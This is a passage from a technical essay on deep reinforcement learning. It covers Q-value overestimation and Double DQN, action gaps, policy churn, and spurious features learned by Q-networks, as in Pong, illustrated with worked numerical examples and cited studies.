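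REINFORCE can't make this mistake. It trains on returns that the agent collects by following a policy, so a return of 2 would appear in the training data for the second state only if the agent had gone forward from there to the end. The agent's random choices would occasionally lead it to do that, but that would then be a return of the policy it was following. REINFORCE could still settle on a poor policy for other reasons.

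Lu and colleagues also designed a version of Q-learning that stores several values for each action and records the later choices each value depends on. It discards a value if no setting of the weights can produce all of those choices. They proved that, if the task is small enough for these records to fit in a table, the model-based form of the algorithm finds the best policy the weights allow. In that case, each value it keeps is the true return of a policy the agent can follow.

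## How taking the maximum favours overestimated actions

Q-values can also be too high because of noise. Even if a network's Q-values are right on average, the highest one is usually too high. An action can have the highest Q-value because it is the best one or because its error happens to be large and positive, and greedy selection picks it in either case. The training target also uses the maximum Q-value, so the error spreads to other Q-values.

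### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Both estimates fall below 0 only a quarter of the time, so the higher one is usually positive, and it averages 0.56. With ten such actions, the highest estimate averages 1.54, and with 18, the most in any Atari game, it averages about 1.82.

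The general argument doesn't need normal or independent errors. If a* is the best action, the maximum can never be lower than the estimate for a*, and that estimate is right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat{Q}(a)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{Q}(a^*)\right] = \max_a Q(a)$$

The left side is strictly larger if some other action's estimate sometimes comes out higher.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in decision analysis. If an analyst makes unbiased estimates of what several projects are worth and picks the highest, the chosen project will on average be worth less than its estimate. Their original simulation understated the effect. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* gives these results for three alternatives whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1:

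| Gap between neighboring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, the analyst usually makes the right choice and still expects too much from it.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this problem in Q-learning. They showed that if n actions are equally good and the errors in their Q-values are uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, the maximum Q-value is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. They expected the bias to be large in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and small in board games, where few moves are.

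The errors can arise without randomness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) fitted a separate curve for each of ten equally good actions, using the true values at a sample of states. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. Curves flexible enough to pass through every sampled point were even further off between the points, so a larger network wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

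### How bootstrapping compounds the bias

Suppose every maximum adds an upward bias of b. If the Q-values in the next state are already too high by e, the training target is too high by γ(e + b). Starting from no error, the bias grows to γb, then γb + γ²b, and so on, until it settles at

$$\frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}$$

If each maximum adds an upward bias of b and the episode continues indefinitely, the Q-values are too high by 9b when γ = 0.9 and by 99b when γ = 0.99. In the second case, a bias of only 0.1 at each maximum would make them almost 10 too high. The bias has fewer steps to build up if the episode is about to end. With γ = 0.99 and 100 maxima remaining, the Q-values are about 63b too high.

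This calculation assumes that the noise never shrinks. When the Q-values are stored in a table and the learning rates are suitable, the noise does shrink, so the bias doesn't contradict Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof. But the bias can shrink slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) studied a simple task with k actions whose rewards have a standard deviation of σ. After n episodes, the bias is at least of the order of σ√(k log k)/√n for any rule that explores enough. At that rate, halving the bias takes four times as many episodes.

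Overestimation can reverse the order of the values along a route. Thrun and Schwartz considered an agent that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, so correct Q-values rise as it gets closer. With five equally good actions and errors of up to 0.1 either way, each maximum is about 0.067 too high. If γ is 0.98, the action that reaches the goal has a value of 1, but the action one step earlier has a higher value of 0.98 × 1.067, or about 1.045. For this level of noise, Thrun and Schwartz expected Q-learning to fail whenever γ was above about 0.94.

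They also trained a simulated robot to drive around an obstacle to a goal. Even their best method failed completely when γ was 0.98. With one type of neural network, the learned values were often too high by at least 10, although no return in the task could exceed 1.

### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) tested Q-learning on roulette. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or stop playing, which pays $0. After 100,000 updates for every action, with γ = 0.95 and a standard learning rate, Q-learning's estimates for the bets ranged from $22.63 to $22.67. With a learning rate that shrank more slowly, the estimates were about $9.60, still above the $0 estimate for stopping, so a greedy agent would keep betting.

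Van Hasselt's solution was to keep two tables, A and B, and use each experience to update only one of them, chosen at random. When the update is for table A, that table chooses the best next action and table B supplies its value:

$$\text{target for } A = r + \gamma\, Q_B\!\left(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')\right)$$

An action may look best in A because of a lucky series of rewards, but B learned from other experiences, so that luck does not inflate B's value for the action. In roulette, this method approached the correct values much faster.

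Double Q-learning can also make the values too low. In state A of the two-state task, the true values are 1.8 for "go" and 1 for "take". If every estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the ordinary maximum averages about 2.05. With two independent sets of estimates, the first set picks the wrong action about 29% of the time. The second set then gives an unbiased estimate of the worse action's value, so the average is about 1.57. Van Hasselt proved that the double estimate is never too high on average, and that it is too low whenever the first set sometimes picks a worse action. When the values are stored in a table, double Q-learning converges to the optimal values under conditions similar to those for Q-learning.

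Double Q-learning sometimes chose better actions without estimating values much more accurately. In a small grid where each step gave −12 or +10 at random, it earned much more reward than Q-learning. Yet after 10,000 steps, its estimate of the starting state's value was not much closer than Q-learning's to the correct value of about 0.36.

### Double DQN on Atari

Double DQN applies this idea using the two networks that DQN already has. The current network, with weights θ, chooses the next action, and the target network, with the older weights θ⁻, evaluates it:

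$$r + \gamma\, Q\!\left(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\,\theta^-\right)$$

Double DQN leaves the rest of DQN unchanged. It only partly separates choosing an action from evaluating it, because the target network is a copy of the online network and has many of the same errors. Immediately after each copy, the two networks are identical, so Double DQN computes the same targets as ordinary DQN.

To measure overestimation, van Hasselt and colleagues compared trained agents' average Q-values with the discounted rewards the agents went on to collect. DQN's predictions were too high in all 49 games tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, they grew so large that the researchers had to plot them on a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores fell as the predictions rose. Double DQN's predictions were much closer to its actual returns.

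Double DQN also scored higher than DQN. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, the median over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. The score on Asterix rose from 70% to 180%. Only the training target had changed, so this is good evidence that overestimation was harming DQN. But not every game benefited. The score on Centipede fell from 63% to 21%, and DQN had already played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns.

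### Overestimation in recent agents

Double DQN left much of the overestimation in place. Nagarajan, White and Machado found in *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) that it still overestimated its returns in 56 of 57 Atari games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where their agents earned no reward. They measured overestimation by having nearly greedy agents play full episodes and subtracting the average return, computed with clipped rewards, from the average Q-value.

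Their own algorithm is closer to the 2010 method. It trains two sets of Q-values on different batches of data and uses each set to evaluate the actions selected with the other. The two sets share all but the last layer of the network. The algorithm reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and scored higher than Double DQN in 47. It makes half as many updates as Double DQN, which might have explained the reduction, but overestimation was still lower when the researchers doubled the number of updates.

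Using entirely separate networks for the two sets of Q-values reduced the bias further but did not improve play. The Q-values were often too low, and the typical score was 23% above Double DQN's, compared with 31% for the shared network. Giving each network its own replay buffer lowered the Q-values again and substantially hurt performance. Shared layers make the two sets' errors more alike, but they also seem to help the network learn useful features.

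Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, kept DQN's maximum but changed how the network produces its Q-values. They added a final layer that takes one number per action, averages these numbers, and adds a multiple of the average to each. For example, with a multiple of 2, outputs of 3 and 1 average 2, so the layer adds 4 to both and gives Q-values of 7 and 5. One update can then change all the Q-values in a state together, and the network doesn't have to learn a large number for each action separately. The layer substantially reduced DQN's overestimation and improved its overall performance on 57 Atari games. The bias therefore depends on how a network learns its values as well as on the maximum.

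The problem also occurs outside Atari. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) trained DQN on a changing version of MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. DQN drastically overestimated the values near the goal, and Double DQN reduced the error but did not remove it. *QSIM* (2026) examined QMIX, which learns a joint Q-value for a team of agents, on combat tasks in the video game StarCraft. QMIX's predictions rose well above the discounted rewards the team received. Replacing the maximum in the target with a weighted average over similar joint actions brought the predictions closer to those rewards.

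### When the lower estimate is too low

Many algorithms for robot control train a separate policy to choose actions that a critic values highly. *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) explains that Double DQN's correction did not fully remove overestimation in these tasks, so researchers turned to clipped double Q-learning. This method trains two critics and uses the lower of their two values in the target:

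$$r + \gamma \min\left(Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\right)$$

The policy chooses the action a′. If the two critics' errors are independent of each other and of that choice, and have a standard deviation of 1, the lower of their two values averages 0.56 below the true value. Bootstrapping compounds this bias as it would an upward one. With γ = 0.99 and noise that never shrinks, the values would end up about 56 too low.

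Underestimation should be less extreme with real critics, because they train on the same data and towards the same target, which makes their errors similar. The policy also tends to choose actions that the critics overestimate, which pushes the values up, but nothing ensures that this cancels the downward bias from taking the lower value. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) lists three earlier algorithms designed to counter underestimation in TD3, which introduced the lower-of-two target.

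Low values can also discourage exploration. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, studied soft actor-critic, which also uses the lower of two critics' estimates. When they shrank the policy network to as little as 1% of its usual size, the agents performed worse, their actions became less varied and their critics gave lower values. Full-sized policies trained on the small policies' data also did worse, which suggests that poor exploration was part of the cause.

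The researchers described the lower values as underestimation, but they had compared them with a full-sized agent's values, not with actual returns. A weaker policy earns less, so some of the drop may have been accurate. Stronger evidence of underestimation is that the small policies often improved considerably when the researchers used the average or the higher of the two value estimates instead of the lower one. In some tasks, the small policies beat the original full-sized agent.

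### Why trying an action tends to correct its value

An agent that keeps learning while it acts has some protection against overestimation. Suppose the table for state A has the correct value of 1.8 for "go" but gives "take" a value of 5 instead of 1. A greedy agent chooses "take", receives 1 and, with a learning rate of 0.5, lowers the entry to 3. Two more attempts lower it to 2 and then 1.5, so the agent switches to "go" after three episodes of choosing the worse action.

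Underestimates don't get corrected this way because a greedy agent avoids the underrated action, as in the first section's example. Only random exploration can reveal the mistake. Van Hasselt similarly noted that mostly greedy exploration helped Q-learning in the grid experiment because the agent tried overrated actions more often.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try new actions. In the previous section's example, the replay buffer had no record of "take" in B, so a value of 10 for that action fitted the data perfectly. Taking the maximum makes missing data a bigger problem, because if the network guesses the values of many unrecorded actions, some guesses will be too high, and the target will use the highest. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the error in such guesses extrapolation error and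 notes that the estimates can be arbitrarily bad when there is too little similar data.

The errors can also compound. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes a feedback loop in which an action's overestimated value raises the target for a recorded action. Training toward that target raises the recorded action's value, which can raise the overestimated value again because networks give similar values to similar inputs.

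In the datasets used in *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), actions averaged about 60 to 80% of the maximum possible size, but the actions with the highest learned Q-values were almost always at the very edge of the allowed range, beyond anything in the data. If a network's values rise towards the edge of the data, they can keep rising beyond it because there is no data there to correct them. Normalizing the signals inside the network didn't stop this.

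One remedy is to make the network pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. Thrun and Schwartz suggested in 1993 adding artificial training examples with low values, to offset overestimation where data are sparse. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead calculates the targets using actions with less uncertain values. Both approaches risk rejecting a good action just because the data don't include it.

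### Is the agent pursuing its errors?

One could conclude that a greedy agent pursues errors in its Q-values rather than reward, because when all actions are equally good, those errors alone determine which one it takes. One could also conclude that the agent pursues reward but has mistaken beliefs about where to find it.

The optimizer's curse supports the second description. Smith and Winkler's analyst wants the most valuable project, and being disappointed on average doesn't show that the analyst wanted an overestimate. The agent can also choose well despite its errors. Suppose the true values of 18 actions and the errors in their estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. The chosen action's estimate will average about 2.57, half of it error, so the agent will get about 1.29 on average, compared with 0 for a random choice and 1.82 for a perfectly informed one. If the errors were three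 times as large, the agent would still average about 0.58, but its estimate would average 5.76.

Overestimation doesn't affect choices when it is equal for all actions. For example, adding 100 to every Q-value leaves the same action on top in every state. The bias from taking a maximum isn't uniform, though, because it enters only through bootstrapping. In roulette, errors decided which of the 170 bets looked best, but that hardly mattered because nearly all of them lose the same amount on average. The harm came from the error that all the bets shared, which made each look better than walking away. Walking away ended the episode, so its target contained no maximum and its value had no bias.

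The roulette result is also hard to explain on the mistaken-beliefs view. Someone who had placed the same one-dollar bet 100,000 times would have lost about $5,300 and would be unlikely to think that another was worth $22. The Q-learning agent had that much experience of every bet. Its error came from its learning rule, which uses the highest of its noisy estimates as the value of continuing, so more experience corrected the error only very slowly.

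An agent that accounted for its uncertainty would trust its highest estimates less. Smith and Winkler propose using Bayesian methods to adjust estimates before comparing them. Suppose true values usually lie between about -1 and 1. An estimate of 3 with a typical error of 3 should shrink to 0.3, while an estimate of 2 with a typical error of 0.5 should shrink only to 1.6, so the second action becomes the better choice. A standard DQN can't make this adjustment because it has only one number for each action and no measure of how reliable that number is.

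Describing the agent as having mistaken beliefs therefore works best when it can try its preferred action and learn from the result. For an offline agent that chooses actions at the edge of the allowed range, the actions missing from the data may be a better guide to its behavior than the reward function. It still picks the action with the highest predicted return, but that prediction may have little to do with any reward it has observed.

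Some policy-gradient agents also favour overestimated actions. In TD3 and soft actor-critic, training adjusts the policy toward actions with high critic estimates, including overestimates. Deleting the critic after training doesn't remove this bias, because the policy has already learned to prefer those actions. REINFORCE can make a bad action more likely after a lucky return, but it uses new returns for each update, so these errors tend to average out. PPO's critic estimates the value of the current policy without taking a maximum over actions.

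## Whether the order of Q-values matters more than their size

A greedy agent uses its Q-values only to find the action with the highest one. An error in a Q-value therefore affects what the agent does only if it changes which action has the highest value, and many errors are too small to do that.

### The action gap

The action gap in a state is the difference between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions. If every estimate in that state is off by less than half the gap, the best action still has the highest estimate. In state A of the two-state task, the true values are 1.8 for "go" and 1 for "take", so the gap is 0.8. With any errors below 0.4, the estimate for "go" stays above 1.4 and the estimate for "take" stays below it, so a greedy agent still chooses "go".

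Smaller errors can reverse the order in state B. The values there are 2 for "take" and 1.62 for "back", a gap of 0.38, so an error slightly above 0.19 in each value can be enough. If the agent overestimated "back" by 0.39 and underestimated "take" by 0.39, it would value "back" at 2.01 and "take" at 1.61. It would then walk between A and B forever and collect nothing.

Under the general bound from the second section, errors of at most ε reduce the return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, the bound allows a loss of 8, but the agent can lose at most 2 in this task because the best possible return is 2 and the worst is 0. If all errors are just under 0.19, the agent loses nothing, yet the bound allows a loss of about 3.8.

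The bound is loose because it assumes that the agent loses the full 2ε at every step. To lose that much on one choice, the agent must face two actions whose true values differ by exactly 2ε, with the better one underestimated by ε and the worse one overestimated by ε. If the difference is larger, the agent chooses correctly, and if it is smaller, a wrong choice loses only that difference.

Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a tighter bound for tasks with two actions. It assumes that small gaps are rare. More exactly, the share of states with a gap above 0 but no larger than t is at most c tᶻ, where c and z are constants and each state counts according to how often the optimal policy visits it. If no error exceeds ε, costly mistakes can happen only in states with gaps of at most 2ε, so

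$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; C \cdot 2\varepsilon \cdot c\,(2\varepsilon)^{z}$$

The factor 2ε is the most value the agent can lose from one mistake, and c(2ε)ᶻ limits the share of states where a mistake can lose any value. C allows for discounting and for the agent visiting different states from the optimal policy. In the most favorable case, C is 1/(1 − γ). Setting z = 0 and c = 1 then assumes nothing about the gaps and recovers the general bound. If z = 1, halving ε cuts the bound to a quarter. With γ = 0.9, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, raising z from 0 to 1 lowers the bound from 2 to 0.4.

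Farahmand illustrated the effect on a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95. After k rounds of updates, the largest error in the Q-values shrank roughly in proportion to 0.95^k, while the lost return shrank roughly in proportion to 0.95^(1.85k). At those rates, 50 rounds would reduce the error by a factor of about 13 and the lost return by a factor of about 115. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses a similar condition on gaps to tighten its error bounds.

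### What an agent's choices reveal

An observer who sees only a greedy agent's choices can't tell whether its Q-values are the right size. Adding a number c(s) to every Q-value in a state s doesn't change which action has the highest Q-value, even if c(s) differs from state to state.

The altered Q-values may be accurate predictions of a different reward, since they are the optimal Q-values for a task in which each step earns r + c(s) − γc(s′) instead of r. For example, adding 10 to both values in B gives 12 for "take" and 11.62 for "back". These values would be correct if moving from A to B earned −9, going back earned 10 and the prize were worth 12. An agent that predicted those rewards perfectly would behave the same as one that predicted the real ones, so watching it play would not show which rewards its network had learned to predict.

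An agent's choices reveal more about its Q-values if it picks actions at random with probabilities that depend on those values. At the temperature of 0.5 used earlier, shrinking the gap in A from 0.8 to 0.08 would lower the probability of "go" from 83% to 54%, so the gap can be estimated from how often the agent chooses each action. Adding a constant to both values would not change these frequencies. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) proves that two such policies choose actions with similar probabilities if the differences between their Q-values are small compared with the temperature. The paper's method raises the temperature in states where two critics disagree. Across 18 simulated control tasks, it reduced the differences in behavior between separately trained agents by up to two orders of magnitude, and their performance remained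 competitive.

### Why gaps can be tiny

An Atari agent chooses about 15 actions a second, and few of them matter much on their own, because the agent can usually make up for a poor action at the next step. Optimal Q-values take this into account, because the value of a bad action assumes that the agent will act perfectly afterwards.

Suppose a reward of 1 is 100 steps away and the agent can either move toward it or wait. With γ = 0.99, moving has a value of about 0.366 and waiting about 0.362, a gap of only 0.0037. If the agent underestimates moving by 0.002 and overestimates waiting by 0.002, it will wait. A single wait loses little value, but it leaves the agent in the same state with the same Q-values, so the agent keeps waiting and never gets the reward. The general bound is tight in this case, because with errors of half the gap it allows a loss of 0.366, which is what the agent loses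 by waiting forever.

Random errors also cause more wrong choices when the gaps between Q-values are small. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* points out that noise can make action selection unstable even if the estimates are right on average. If each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the agent chooses the wrong action about 0.2% of the time in A, 9% of the time in B, and almost half the time in the waiting example. The agent then collects less useful training data.

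### Giving up accuracy to widen the gap

*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating cake earns 1 but has a 50% chance of moving the agent permanently to a bad state. Abstaining earns nothing and is the best policy. With suitable numbers, the optimal value is 0 for abstaining and −0.1 for eating cake, which is the return from eating cake once and abstaining from then on. An agent with γ = 0.9 that ate cake at every opportunity would get about −0.18.

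Bellemare and colleagues therefore changed the training target so that it lowers the values of inferior actions. One version, based on a method called advantage learning, subtracts a fraction α of the difference between the state's highest Q-value and that of the action taken:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \;-\; \alpha\left[\max_b Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The penalty is zero for the action with the highest Q-value. For every other action, it builds up over repeated updates until the gap to the highest Q-value is 1/(1 − α) times its true size. With α = 0.9, the gap in A grows from 0.8 to 8. "Go" keeps its correct value of 1.8, but "take" ends up at −6.2, even though it always earns 1 and no reward in the task is negative.

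A wider gap makes an agent safer from errors only if the gap grows by a larger factor than the errors do. Multiplying all Q-values by ten would multiply both by ten. Advantage learning also increases both by the same factor when an identical error recurs in every target for an inferior action. If the errors are independent from one update to the next, they partly cancel. With α = 0.9 and the state's highest value already settled, their typical size then grows by a factor of about 2.3, while the gap grows by a factor of 10.

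Bellemare and colleagues proved that, with Q-values stored in a table, a rule eventually yields an optimal policy if its target never exceeds the ordinary one and falls below it by at most α times the difference in brackets, where α is less than 1. The values of inferior actions need not converge. An extreme example is the "lazy" rule, which leaves a Q-value unchanged if raising it would not bring it close to the highest. Suppose "go" in A is already at 1.8 and "take" is still at 0. With α = 0.9, the lazy rule would never change the 0, however many times the agent took the reward of 1.

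The researchers first tested wider gaps on a simulated bicycle. The agent made a decision every hundredth of a second and had to balance the bicycle while riding it to a goal a kilometer away. Early policies learned with the ordinary target circled the goal forever, but with a gap-increasing target the agent soon learned to reach it.

They then changed only DQN's update rule and trained agents on 60 Atari games. Advantage learning scored significantly higher than DQN on 37 games and lower on one. A variant that also favors repeating the previous action did better on 35 and worse on one. Across games, advantage learning had a median improvement of 8.4% and an average of 27.0%, while the variant had a median of 9.1% and an average of 32.5%.

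These results are good evidence that DQN doesn't need accurate values for inferior actions, but accuracy may still matter for the best ones. In an episode of Space Invaders, the new agents' highest Q-values were lower than DQN's and closer to realistic returns. Bellemare and colleagues suggested that wider gaps reduce the upward bias of the maximum, which is strongest when Q-values are close together. If so, part of the improvement came from more accurate values for the best actions. The layer that Nagarajan and colleagues added to DQN reduced overestimation and also widened the gaps.

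### Greedy actions change constantly

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a single update changes the order of Q-values by comparing the network's preferred actions before and after the update, on states sampled from the replay buffer. Averaged over training on 15 Atari games, the preferred action changed in about 9% of states for a Double DQN agent and 6% for R2D2, a later agent with memory. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000.

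If an agent's preferred action changes in 10% of states per update, it changes about a million times in each state over 10 million updates. The preferred action still changed in around 5% of states per update after scores had stopped improving, including in Pong, where play was arguably already optimal.

Schaul and colleagues called this policy churn and looked for its cause. Churn continued when they trained the network on a fixed distribution of data and when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with measured returns, but it dropped sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. They concluded that churn probably comes from noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state. Advantage learning reduced churn considerably, which supports the idea that small gaps contribute to it.

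An agent can evidently play well while its ranking of actions keeps changing, perhaps because many of the changes are harmless. If a character is falling, for example, moving left and moving right may have the same result. Schaul and colleagues found that most changes were between actions that don't always do the same thing, but such actions can still lead to equal returns in a particular state. This is a problem for the view that only order matters. A ranking is the same whether the gap between two actions is 0.0001 or 5, so we can't tell from it which changes in order would affect the score.

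Churn also helps the agent explore. In many Atari games, Double DQN still learned well when its usual random moves stopped after the first 2% of training. Performance often collapsed when the agent, still without random moves, chose actions with its target network, which changed only every 120,000 frames. However, the agent got most of the benefit with much less churn than usual, by choosing actions with a separate network updated about once every 1,000 training updates.

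*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) studies how churn, the change an update causes in Q-values for states outside its training batch, affects later training. Churn can alter both the preferred actions and the values used in later targets, which bias the next updates and produce more churn. Tang and Berseth added a penalty for changing the Q-values in a separate batch of data. Double DQN then learned faster and scored higher on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games.

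They found churn in PPO too, so unstable preferences are not unique to agents that take the action with the highest Q-value. PPO limits how far an update can move the policy in the states it trains on, but the same update can move the policy further in other states. A similar penalty on changes in the policy improved PPO's performance in most of the control tasks they tested.

### Predicting a range of values

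DQN normally learns values by regression, adjusting a single number toward each target. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay et al., 2024) replaces this with classification, where the classes are possible sizes of the Q-value. For each action, the network assigns probabilities to a row of evenly spaced values, and the Q-value is their average weighted by those probabilities. If the classes were actions instead, the network would learn to pick the best one, much like a policy.

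If two neighboring values are 1.5 and 2, a target of 1.8 could become a 40% probability of 1.5 and a 60% probability of 2. The most successful method, HL-Gauss, spreads the probability over about six neighboring values in the shape of a normal distribution. Training then reduces the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far the network's probabilities are from the target probabilities.

HL-Gauss clearly outperformed regression across 60 Atari games. In simulated robot manipulation, it raised peak performance by 67%. The researchers also trained a network on the chess program Stockfish's evaluations of moves and had it play the move with the highest value. Without any search, the network nearly matched a version of AlphaZero that ran 400 simulations on chess puzzles.

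The benefit disappeared when the researchers kept the probabilities but trained with squared error, so the new form of output alone did not explain the improvement. HL-Gauss also handled random noise added to the rewards better than regression did. The two-value method in the example above represents each target exactly, yet it performed worse than HL-Gauss, which blurs the target. Good play therefore didn't depend on exact targets, but HL-Gauss still trained the network on how large each return should be, not on rankings.

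### Separating a state's value from the choice of action

Much of a Q-value's size is often irrelevant to choosing an action. In *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values*, Daley, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) tested algorithms on a four-state task in which one action always earned 1 and the others earned −1. With γ = 0.999, the best action has a value of 1,000 and the others 998. An ordinary Q-learning agent has to learn a number close to 1,000 separately for every action, although the difference of 2 determines which action it should choose.

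Some algorithms split each Q-value into a state value, shared by all actions, and an advantage for each action:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \text{Adv}(s,a)$$

Only the advantages affect the order of the Q-values. The split isn't unique, because adding any number to the state value V and subtracting it from every advantage leaves the Q-values unchanged. Dueling DQN, the best-known algorithm of this kind, fixes the split by making the advantages average zero. In state A, that gives a state value of 1.4 and advantages of 0.4 and −0.4.

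Daley and colleagues' own algorithm, Regularized Dueling Q-learning, instead penalizes large numbers in both parts. The smallest numbers that add up to the right Q-values in A are a state value of about 0.93 and advantages of about 0.87 and 0.07. Because only the sums have to be right, the state value can be 0.93 even though that is not the return of the best policy or of a random choice between the two actions. The algorithm still outperformed both DQN and Dueling DQN in all five MinAtar games, using the same network design as Dueling DQN.

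In the four-state task, both dueling methods reduced the error in the Q-values much faster than Q-learning did. Each update to the shared state value changes every action's Q-value at once. Algorithms that learn state values and Q-values as two separate estimates showed no major benefit over Q-learning when the aim was to learn the best policy.

Advantages leave out the state values but rank the actions in each state in the same order as Q-values. In the two-state task, an agent that used advantages in place of Q-values would still learn the wrong policy. The dueling advantages in B are 0.19 for "take" and −0.19 for "back", so the target for "go" in A would be 0.9 × 0.19, or about 0.17. Since "take" in A earns 1, the agent would learn to choose "take" there and never collect the reward of 2.

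### A ranking or a prediction?

Once training has stopped, a greedy agent uses only the order of its Q-values. Replacing a frozen DQN agent's Q-values with a 1 for the highest-valued action in each state and a 0 for the rest would not change how it plays, even though the new values would no longer be predictions of return.

During training, the size of a Q-value in one state can determine the order in another. Suppose the values in B are 1.05 for "take" and 0.9 for "back". They are in the right order, but both are too low. The target for "go" in A is then 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, which is less than the 1 for "take", so the agent will learn to make the wrong choice in A. It will learn the right order in A only if the highest value in B is above about 1.11. REINFORCE doesn't compute targets from a policy network's scores, even when they happen to equal scaled Q-values, because it learns from measured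 returns.

However, only the highest Q-value in the next state enters the target, so advantage learning can assign a value of −6.2 to "take" in A without harming the policy. Q-learning needs the highest value in each state to be reasonably accurate and the other values to be lower. That amounts to an estimate of the state's value plus a choice of action, which PPO also has when it trains a critic alongside its policy.

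Errors in the size of value estimates can also harm PPO. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a small four-room maze in which a PPO agent's critic overestimated the value of rarely visited areas. The resulting updates taught the policy to avoid those areas, so the agent never gathered the data that would have corrected the critic. Waiting for the value estimates to settle before changing the policy avoided the problem.

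## What features deep Q-networks use to predict return

A Q-network can predict return accurately from parts of the screen that don't affect it. DQN's loss compares Q-values with targets for the transitions in the replay buffer, so two networks that give the same Q-values on those transitions have the same loss, even if they use different features of the screen. If two features always change together in the stored data, that data can't show which one the return depends on. When the features later stop changing together, the agent still chooses actions using the ones its network learned to use.

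### When two features always agree

Suppose that in a simple ball game, moving up is worth as much as the height of the ball, on a scale from 0 to 1, and staying still is always worth 0.7. During training, the opponent's paddle is always level with the ball. A linear Q-function estimates the value of moving up from the ball's height b and the paddle's height p:

$$Q(\text{up}) = w_b\, b + w_p\, p$$

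Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly, such as 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 3 and −2. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's feature. Because the two features are always equal, the weights change by the same amount. If both start at 0, they rise together and stop at 0.5.

If the paddle is frozen at 0 while the ball is at height 1, moving up is still worth 1, but the Q-function values it at 0.5. Not moving has a value of 0.7, so the greedy agent doesn't move and loses 0.3 of return, even though its Q-values had no errors during training. More learning may not help, because a greedy agent avoids an action whose estimated value is too low.

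The starting weights also matter, because these updates never change the difference between them. If the ball's weight starts at 0.6 and the paddle's at 0, they finish at 0.8 and 0.2. With the paddle frozen, moving up has a value of 0.8, and the agent chooses correctly. Two agents with different random starting weights could therefore score the same throughout training but behave differently afterwards.

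A more prominent feature contributes more to the estimate. If the paddle's input were twice as large as the ball's, its weight would grow twice as fast. If both weights started at 0, the ball's would end at 0.2 and the paddle's at 0.4, and the paddle would contribute 80% of the estimate.

Real features rarely match perfectly, and when they differ, using the right one does give a lower loss, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose the two heights, each measured from its average, have equal variance and a correlation of 0.996. A weight of 0.5 on each then leaves only 0.2% of the variance in the ball's height unexplained. Gradient descent also corrects the sum of the weights about 500 times as fast as the difference between them, so training could easily end before the ball's weight gets close to 1.

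None of this is specific to Q-learning. A policy network would also have to learn that moving up is better only when the ball's height is above 0.7, and it could estimate that height from both objects in the same way.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong is very close to this example, because the opponent's program moves its paddle to follow the ball with a small delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle in 100,000 frames of Pong recorded with a random player.

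Researchers built agents whose decisions people could read. Each agent lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the distances between them, and chooses an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree compared the vertical positions of the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The researchers suggested that the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable signal than the ball because the ball flickers.

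To test this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The readable agents and ordinary agents with convolutional networks both fell to about the level of random play. They had trained all of these agents with PPO, so their main result is about policy-gradient agents, but they found similar drops in DQN agents. One DQN agent that easily beat its opponent in the normal game couldn't return the ball when the opponent was hidden.

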